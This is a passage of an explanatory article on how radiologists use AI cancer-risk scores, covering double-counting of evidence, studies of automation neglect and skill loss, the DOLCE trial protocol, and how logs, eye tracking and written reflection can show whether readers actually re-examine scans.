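But multiplying the two ratios assumes that the score and the spikes are separate pieces of evidence. If the software gave the nodule an 8 largely because of its spikes, the reader has counted them twice. The table shows 1,000 nodules like this one, 200 of them cancers. In both columns, 40 cancers and 40 harmless nodules score 8.

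| Among nodules that score 8 | Spikes unrelated to the score | Spikes largely behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with spikes | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Harmless nodules with spikes | 8 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Risk if the reader sees spikes | 24 of 32 (75%) | 36 of 68 (53%) |
| Risk if the reader sees a smooth edge | 16 of 48 (33%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

When the score is based largely on spikes, most nodules that score 8 have spikes, whether or not the nodules are cancerous. Seeing spikes raises the risk only from 50% to 53%. A reader who treats them as new evidence will arrive at 75% and may recommend an operation. The mistake is easy to make because the reader has gone back to the image and found a real sign of cancer.

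A smooth edge, by contrast, lowers the risk to 33% in both columns. Readers learn little from finding the feature that the software probably responded to, but failing to find it can be informative. They therefore learn more by asking what would make the score wrong.

The starting probability can also include the same feature. Doctors often estimate this probability with a formula such as the Brock or Mayo model, and these formulas combine clinical and imaging characteristics, according to *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk*. A reader who starts from such an estimate, then adjusts it for the score and again for the spikes, could count the spikes three times.

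### Why AI predictions did not help 227 radiologists

A large experiment suggests that radiologists do overlook this overlap. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The main analysis covers cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, not cancer specifically. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinions of five chest specialists, not biopsies.

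The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that optimally combining its output with a radiologist's judgment would reach 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they did no better than without it. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They made performance worse when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent.

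To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that works on the logarithms of the odds, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying. Leaving out a constant, their best-fitting version is:

log odds with AI = 0.87 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × log likelihood ratio of the AI output

A perfect reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own view and the AI's score. The radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight but gave the AI's score a weight of only about 0.25, which means they treated a likelihood ratio of 4 from the AI as if it were about 1.4. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

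The harm comes from the second error, which is treating the AI's score as if the AI and the radiologist had examined different images. The formula fitted best when the likelihood ratio left out what the radiologist had already seen. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a reader who makes only that error moves in the right direction but stops too early. Any decision they change is one that a perfect reader would also have changed.

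A hypothetical case shows how this can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes the score as further evidence for the finding. Treating the score as fully independent evidence would raise the estimate to 79%, and giving it the weight radiologists actually gave it raises the estimate to 59%. But if the AI responded to the same shadow and still reached only 30%, the estimate should probably fall.

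Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how the AI's output should have affected the radiologist's estimate. The last column gives the change in the average distance between that estimate and the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a negative number means the AI helped.

| Radiologist who ignores the overlap would move | Share of readings | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
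| In the right direction, but perhaps too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| In the wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The gains and losses cancel almost exactly when weighted by how often they occurred. The explanation is persuasive but less certain than the result, because Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis.

The patient's history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. To show why, the paper gives the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is the likely cause, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The cough is not in the image, so a radiologist who considers it adds evidence that the AI has not already counted.

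Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, it would be best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output, and to send only a few to a radiologist with AI. Many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own assessment. This seriously challenges the idea that the reader is a safeguard, although the study used an AI from 2019 and readers whose only training with it was a set of instructions and 50 examples.

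### A lung score that did help

The 12 readers in Kim and colleagues' Optellum experiment, which used 300 nodules, made better use of the AI. When they revised their first estimates after seeing the score, the area under the curve rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and every reader improved. The score helped at both risk thresholds that guide treatment.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
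| Cancers rated above 5% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Harmless nodules rated below 5% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Cancers rated above 65% | 52.6% | 63.1% |
| Harmless nodules rated below 65% | 87.3% | 89.9% |

At the 5% threshold, the number of readings that wrongly put a cancer in the lowest-risk group fell from 107 to 38 out of 1,800. These are the errors most likely to delay a diagnosis.

Several features of the experiment may explain why this score helped when the X-ray predictions did not. The software displayed a chart that translated each score into a risk, and readers had an hour's training and 17 practice cases, so they had some idea of how much to rely on a score. Kim and colleagues also suggest that such software uses details of shape and texture that people cannot see, so its score would overlap less with what readers saw themselves. The readers were not told the patient's age or smoking history,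 which probably left them less certain than they would be in a clinic. Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain readers were the ones who gained from AI.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the value of looking. Nobody gave a second estimate without seeing a score, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering. Kim and colleagues compared readers' performance with and without the score but didn't test the score alone, so the readers may have improved only by moving closer to it. Half of the nodules were cancer, and Optellum paid for the study.

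The readers also agreed with each other more on risk categories after seeing the score, with agreement rising from 0.35 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This consistency benefits patients when the score is right, but if the score is wrong, a colleague who has also seen it is a less independent check.

Newer software has produced similar gains. Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes a study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity by 24.3% with little change in false alarms. But finding more does not necessarily help patients. In a lung screening trial covered by AuntMinnie, radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of people when using AI and 32.6% without it, and recommended follow-up scans about twice as often with AI. After about seven months, doctors had not diagnosed lung cancer in anyone in either group. Seven months is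 too short to rule out a benefit, but the extra scans had already added to the workload.

### Looking to keep the skill

A reader may have good reason to inspect an image even when accepting the score would serve the current patient just as well. Lim and colleagues point out that over-reliance and loss of skill reinforce each other, because clinicians who rely on a tool practise less and then become worse at judging when to rely on it. Pesapane adds that a tool can be accurate when a hospital installs it and then deteriorate without any visible malfunction. Readers who can no longer judge a nodule themselves are unlikely to notice the decline.

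A radiologist can look at the image for this reason without overruling the score. They could write down their own estimate, follow the score anyway, and compare both with the biopsy result. The objection about accuracy would not apply, and the only drawback would be the time it takes.

It is less clear how much skill radiologists lose. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked three senior radiologists to reread 980 chest CT scans they had reported before they first used AI. When they reread the scans, the radiologists had worked with an AI nodule detector for about 26 months. The table gives the share of scans in which they reported at least one nodule.

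| Reading | Scans with a reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original report, before AI | 37.8% |
| Reread without AI, after about 26 months of using it | 26.5% |
| Reread again, after three months without AI | 43.2% |

The drop and recovery would make sense if the radiologists had come to depend on the AI's prompts and then regained the habit of searching. Most of the change concerned nodules of 5 mm or less. But no one established which nodules were real, so fewer reports could also mean fewer false alarms. The original reports came from everyday practice, whereas the radiologists did the rereads from the images alone, which may explain some of the drop. By the last round they were reading the same scans for the third time, which may explain some of the rise. There was also no comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI. Even if dependence on AI did cause the drop, detection recovered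 after three months without it, which suggests the radiologists had fallen out of the habit of searching rather than lost the skill.

AI can also help people acquire a skill. In a field experiment with 336 medical students, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that students diagnosed lung cancer better if they had trained with AI or had its help during the diagnosis, and best with both. But unlike a busy radiologist who accepts scores, students who use AI as a tutor have to work through cases. Training with AI may also have unwanted effects, since some novices' search patterns stayed irregular after Belde and colleagues removed it.

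### Conditions for a useful second look

A second look is most useful when it could change what happens next. These examples use a ratio of 2.9 for spikes, a ratio of about 0.6 for a smooth edge, and the risks that go with the Optellum scores, and they assume for simplicity that edge and score are independent. Spikes on a nodule with a score of 3 raise its risk from 0.8% to about 2%, still below the 5% threshold. A smooth edge on a nodule with a score of 10 lowers its risk from 93% to about 88%, still far above 65%. But at a score of 5, a smooth edge lowers the risk from 5.6% to about 3%, which could spare the patient a biopsy. At either end of the scale, only stronger evidence can change the plan. Calcium in the nodule, for example, would mean that the score does not apply.

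The second look should also draw on information the software did not have. When the score is based on a single image, an earlier scan showing no growth can be given full weight alongside it, and so can the patient's history. Another look at the edge of the nodule may add very little. A clinician who finds nothing new should usually base the decision on the score and the starting probability.

Radiologists also need to know how often they are right when they overrule the tool, counted separately for alarms and all-clears. Pesapane recommends writing one line about every disagreement, so that after a year the department knows where the tool fails on its own patients. With biopsy and follow-up results added, this log would show whether a radiologist resembles those in the prostate study, who were good at spotting the tool's false alarms but raised at least four of their own for each cancer they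 caught that the tool had missed. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. If it is ten times as harmful, overruling an all-clear is justified once the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Clinicians also need time for a second look. The prostate radiologists typically took 123 seconds to decide alone and about 21 seconds more to consider the AI's answer afterwards. Lim and colleagues accept that in emergency medicine the harm from such delays may outweigh the benefit of critical engagement. Most cancer imaging is less urgent, but at 21 extra seconds per case, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would need another 35 minutes.

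Whether the reader or the software is more accurate matters only where the software has produced a result. An Optellum score for one nodule provides no evidence about the rest of the lungs, so searching there can help even if the software scores nodules more accurately than the reader. If the tool also detects nodules, the absence of a mark is evidence too, and the reader has to weigh a faint suspicion in an unmarked area against it.

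## Designing a study that tells inspection from acceptance

To judge whether a second look helped a patient, researchers must first know that it took place. Most of the experiments recorded only what readers decided, and a few added eye movements or speech. Research on AI explanations has a similar gap. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies and note that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance; a clinician could do well on all three without reopening an image.

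To tell inspection from acceptance, researchers need several records of the same reader on the same case, with clocks that agree.

### What a software log records

Viewing software can log when a reader opens each slice of a scan, zooms, changes the contrast and enters a decision, as well as when the score appears. If the reader enters a decision three seconds after the score appears, with no other logged action in between, they probably did not go back through the scan.

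Den Boer, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2018), in *Volumetric image interpretation in radiology*, logged 20 Dutch radiology trainees as they read four CT cases each. The software recorded between 1,500 and more than 6,000 entries per case. The researchers distinguished long runs, which covered more than half of the slices, from oscillations, which were short movements through less than a quarter of them. The trainees also thought aloud, and the researchers matched 98% of their remarks to the scrolling at that moment.

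During long runs, 64% of the trainees' remarks were about spotting things in the image, compared with 49% during oscillations, when they talked more about what a finding was and what it meant. Short movements around a nodule are therefore only weak evidence that a reader is analysing it. When trainees paused scrolling, they mostly talked about diagnosis and advice, probably because they were typing their answers. A reader who pauses after a score appears could be thinking, typing or taking a phone call.

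Researchers do not always use what their software could record. Moturu, Komolafe and colleagues (2026) built a viewer for *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays* with controls for zoom, contrast and the opacity of the AI's marks. They list reading times, marked lesions, recommendations and survey answers as their data, but not how the two radiologists used those controls.

### What a log cannot show

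A log records which slices were on the screen but not whether anyone looked at them. Reading times are even harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median time per case fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds with AI. Readers may have stopped checking, or the AI may have helped them decide easy cases sooner. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports that radiologists in Singapore saved 18 seconds per mammogram on women without cancer and 11 seconds on women with it. The same pattern would appear whether the AI sensibly reassured the radiologists or they carelessly skipped checking the images.

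Radiologists can read scans differently without taking more or less time. At a university hospital in Leiden, Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues (2025, *Radiology AI Lab*) had four radiologists read 32 chest CT scans with and without marks that the researchers presented as AI output. The average reading time barely differed (3.9 minutes with the marks, 4.1 without), but the radiologists made more and shorter fixations when the marks were present.

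Counting how often readers click "accept" does not show whether they inspected the image. Three radiologists in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of the AI's suggestions. The one who accepted 41% may have been the most careful of the three or the most dismissive of the AI.

A reader can open the right evidence without using it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe a "looking but not seeing" effect from earlier research, in which people viewed all the information they needed to recognize a wrong recommendation but followed it anyway. A viewing log is therefore better at ruling inspection out than at confirming it. If the slices with the nodule never returned to the screen, the reader did not re-examine the nodule on them.

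### DOLCE: one decision without the score, one with it

The British study DOLCE was designed to record how Optellum's lung score would change decisions about real patients. Its protocol, *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool* (O'Dowd, Berovic and colleagues, 2024), plans for 2,000 patients at 12 English hospital trusts. Each patient has a nodule of 5 to 30 mm found on a CT scan done for a reason other than suspected lung cancer.

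1. The hospital's usual team decides on the next step and records it without knowing the score.
2. The team then sees the score, either in the same meeting or in a separate research meeting, but not the results of any later PET scan or biopsy.
3. The team records what it would have done with the score.
4. Researchers follow the patient for a year to establish the diagnosis.

A firm diagnosis of cancer requires tissue from a biopsy or operation. A nodule counts as harmless if tissue confirms this, or if it disappears or grows by less than 25% in volume over 12 months. The researchers will analyse the results with and without patients whose diagnosis is only probable.

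With this design, researchers could measure harmful and helpful switch rates at the software's natural error rate, which they could not do in the experiments with planted errors. The protocol also includes a simple rule that discharges patients based on the software's output alone. Comparing the team's decisions with this rule could show whether the team adds anything to the software's output.

But the protocol doesn't include recording whether anyone reopened the scan between the two decisions. A team that changes its plan after seeing a score of 8 may have re-examined the nodule or just read the number, and one member may look while the others agree without looking. The second decision is also mainly hypothetical, so the team has less reason to check, although the protocol does allow that decision to change the patient's care. A viewer log covering the minutes between the two decisions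 would supply much of the missing information. In April 2025, the registry entry reproduced on CenterWatch's *DOLCE* page still listed the study as recruiting.

### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) combined more kinds of record, though on a different task. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ward had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse.

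Each physician saw six patients. For each one, they chose an initial dose, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. They then saw an invented AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and answered again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme under- or overdoses.

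| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Physician would stop the treatment | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average fixations on the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

According to the abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes physicians who would not have stopped the treatment but wanted another opinion. Before seeing any advice, physicians wanted another opinion in 40% of trials. These requests are worth recording because they reveal doubt that a final decision can hide. Junior physicians made them more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

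The researchers also measured how far the advice moved each dose:

influence = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The same formula would work for malignancy scores. If a reader first puts the risk of cancer at 20%, sees a score that corresponds to 64% and settles on 42%, the reader has moved 22 of the 44 points, an influence of 0.5. A study that recorded only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" could miss this shift.

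The eye-tracking data change how the 83% should be interpreted. After unsafe advice, physicians looked more at the AI screen, but not detectably more at the explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that physicians were investigating why the advice might be wrong. However, the physicians had assessed the patient minutes earlier and may have recognised an absurd dose from memory. Memory would be less helpful for spotting a score that is wrong by two or three points. The finding is tentative because only 19 of the 38 physicians had usable eye-tracking data.

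Asking the physicians would not have revealed where they looked. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), reports that physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each kind of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

None of these instruments covers pressure from colleagues. In one of the two unsafe cases each physician saw, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the treatment. Two junior physicians gave in and let the treatment go ahead.

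### What written reflection adds

A clinician's own notes can capture pressures like these. *Reflective analysis in radiography research* (Chau, Ago and colleagues, 2026) sets out a seven-stage method, RAD-RA (Reflective Analysis for Radiography), for radiographers who want to study their own practice. They systematically record their professional experience in the first person, then analyse the notes by an explicit procedure. Unlike the reflective writing students do to learn, these notes are research data, and others can examine how the writer drew conclusions from them.

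Chau and colleagues recommend the method for studying how practitioners interpret and respond to AI. In her notes, a reader might write that she was eleven cases behind when she took a score of 8 at face value, or that she feared having to explain a disagreement. A log would show only that she spent three seconds on the case. But she won't record skipping the image if she doesn't realise she did it. The notes are most useful alongside a log, which lets a researcher check whether she reopened the scan in the cases she remembers reading carefully.

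### One reader, ten cases

In this invented example, a radiologist judges ten lung nodules. For each one, she records a first judgment with a short reason, sees a score, makes a final judgment and then explains it. Scores of 7 or more point to a biopsy, and scores of 4 or less point to a repeat scan later ("Scan"). The software scores only the nodule she has selected, so the example leaves out the search for unmarked cancers. The log and gaze columns cover the time after the score appears.

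| Case | First judgment | Score | Log | Gaze | Final judgment | Spoken reason | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan: small | 2 | Nothing, 2 s | Score only | Scan | "It agrees." | Acceptance |
| 2 | Scan: smooth | 8 | Nothing, 3 s | Score only | Biopsy | "Eight is high." | Acceptance |
| 3 | Scan: smooth | 8 | Scrolls past the nodule and on, 7 s | 2 s at the nodule's place on the screen | Scan | "Smooth edge." | Dismissal |
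| 4 | Biopsy: spikes | 9 | Enlarges nodule, opens earlier scan, 25 s | No signal | Biopsy | "Spikes, and it has grown." | Reflective engagement |
| 5 | Scan: small | 7 | Nothing, 2 s | Score only | Scan | "It overcalls these." | Dismissal |
| 6 | Scan: smooth | 8 | Enlarges nodule, 6 s | 2 s at one point on the edge | Biopsy | "There's a spike." | Confirming look |
| 7 | Biopsy: large | 3 | Changes contrast, opens earlier scan, 31 s | Whole nodule, both scans | Scan | "On a fissure, and no growth." | Reflective engagement |
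| 8 | Scan: small | 3 | Nothing, 12 s | Back and forth between two scans already open | Scan | "No bigger than last year." | Reflective engagement |
| 9 | Biopsy: large | 4 | Opens earlier scan, 28 s | Whole nodule, both scans | Biopsy | "Smooth, but double last year's size." | Reflective engagement |
| 10 | Biopsy: uneven edge | 2 | Nothing, 3 s | Score only | Scan | "Smooth and round." | Acceptance |

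A researcher who has only the final judgments and the scores, and who counts agreement as acceptance and disagreement as reflective engagement, classifies four cases correctly (1, 2, 9 and 10). With the log, the researcher can count any return to the nodule as reflective engagement and otherwise use the final judgment to tell acceptance from dismissal. This rule classifies seven cases correctly. It also classifies seven correctly with gaze alone, or with speech alone if naming a feature of the image counts as a return to it.

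However, they are not the same seven cases. The log misses case 8 because both scans were already open. The eye tracker lost its signal in case 4. In case 10, she gives a reason based on the image that contradicts her first judgment, although she never looked at the image again.

None of these rules works for cases 3 and 6. In case 3 she disagrees with the score, scrolls past the nodule, looks at the right part of the screen and names a feature of the image. The researcher can find the mistake only by aligning the recordings in time. While the slices with the nodule are on the screen, she is looking at the report, and by the time she looks at the nodule's position, she has scrolled further down the lungs. The reason she gives aloud is the same one she gave before seeing the score.

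In case 6, only the final judgment suggests that the clinician simply accepted the score, while the other three records suggest reflective engagement. She had called the edge smooth before she saw the AI's score of 8. She then went to one point on the edge, found a spike and stopped. She didn't check the rest of the edge or the earlier scan, though she checked both in cases 7 and 9. She was most likely looking for something to justify the score.

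That classification is still a judgment, so two researchers should make it independently to see how often they agree. Case 1 is debatable too, since she had examined the nodule carefully a moment before. Her readiness to change her mind is also hard to judge from any single case. The best evidence for it is that, after the same kind of check, she came to agree with the score in case 7 but still disagreed with it in case 9.

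### How many cases would reveal a problem?

A correct score reveals little about uncritical acceptance, because a reader who checks it and one who doesn't will often reach the same decision. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, 200 cases contain only about ten errors:

200 × 0.05 = 10

Ten wrong scores are too few to measure how often one reader adopts them. If she adopts three of the ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A reader whose true rate is 10% has a 35% chance of adopting none of the ten (0.9^10).

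Missed cancers in screening are much rarer. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten. A radiologist would have to read 10,000 mammograms to see about five such misses, which is 100 days' work at 100 a day. Even DOLCE may include very few of the most dangerous errors. Its planners assumed that the software would discharge 0.4% of the patients with cancer whom the usual risk formula would have kept under care. If 200 of the 2,000 patients had cancer, that would be about one person.

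To capture enough AI errors, researchers can add them to a test set or observe ordinary work for a long time. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as in Milan, a set of 200 cases contains 60 errors, but readers may become suspicious. Showing them correct advice first, as Festor and colleagues did, only partly prevents this. Long observation keeps the natural error rate, but readers can't wear an eye tracker and explain every decision for 100 days.

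In a combined study, software could log every case for a year, including each reader's judgments before and after seeing the score. Once biopsies and follow-up scans had shown where the score was wrong, researchers would closely examine the logs from those cases and from a random sample of cases where it was right. The same readers would also do one enriched session with eye tracking, giving their reasons aloud.

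### The effect of being watched

People may check more when someone is watching, and the logs from ordinary work would help with this problem too. In the intensive care study, the researcher who recorded the answers sat out of sight, but the physicians whose eyes were tracked wore special glasses and carried a laptop in a backpack. In Leiden, at least two observers monitored each radiologist. If a reader reopens the scan after 60% of scores in a test session but after only 20% in ordinary work, the session overestimates how much she usually inspects.

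People still make errors when they are being watched, however. In a prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues told 120 medical students that the software's alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. When the alerts were wrong, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% when they had no alerts. In a further analysis, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that students spent less time viewing drug references when they had alerts, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the alerts were wrong.

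### Could hospitals monitor readers routinely?

Equipment costs need not prevent such a study. The equipment on the Leiden laboratory's price list costs roughly €20,000 to €25,000 in total, or about €10,000 for a hospital that already has the furniture, image viewer and reporting software. A study that uses only logs should cost much less.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Nagendran and colleagues write that eye tracking in real clinical settings would require less intrusive equipment and a way to address the privacy concerns of filming staff and patients. The Leiden laboratory also recorded heart rate and facial expressions, which could reveal stress or health problems to an employer. Even a plain log records how fast each person works and when they stop. A manager could use it to pressure slow readers, and a lawyer could use it against a radiologist who did not reopen a scan. The experiment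 on keeping AI results suggested that readers who expect to be held responsible for disagreeing with the AI may find it safer to agree.

Readers may also click just to have an inspection logged. If a hospital requires the nodule to be on the screen for five seconds after each score, busy readers will learn to leave it there that long, whether or not they examine it. Case 3 would pass such a test. Eye movements are harder to fake, but they could also become a ritual, which would take time from real inspection.

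These objections are strongest when a hospital uses the records to judge individuals. Logs pooled across a department would be less intrusive and could still show, for example, that hardly anyone reopens a scan after a low score. The hospital could then change the display or the workload. Eye tracking seems better suited to voluntary training sessions, where a reader can go back to a missed cancer and see whether they looked at it.
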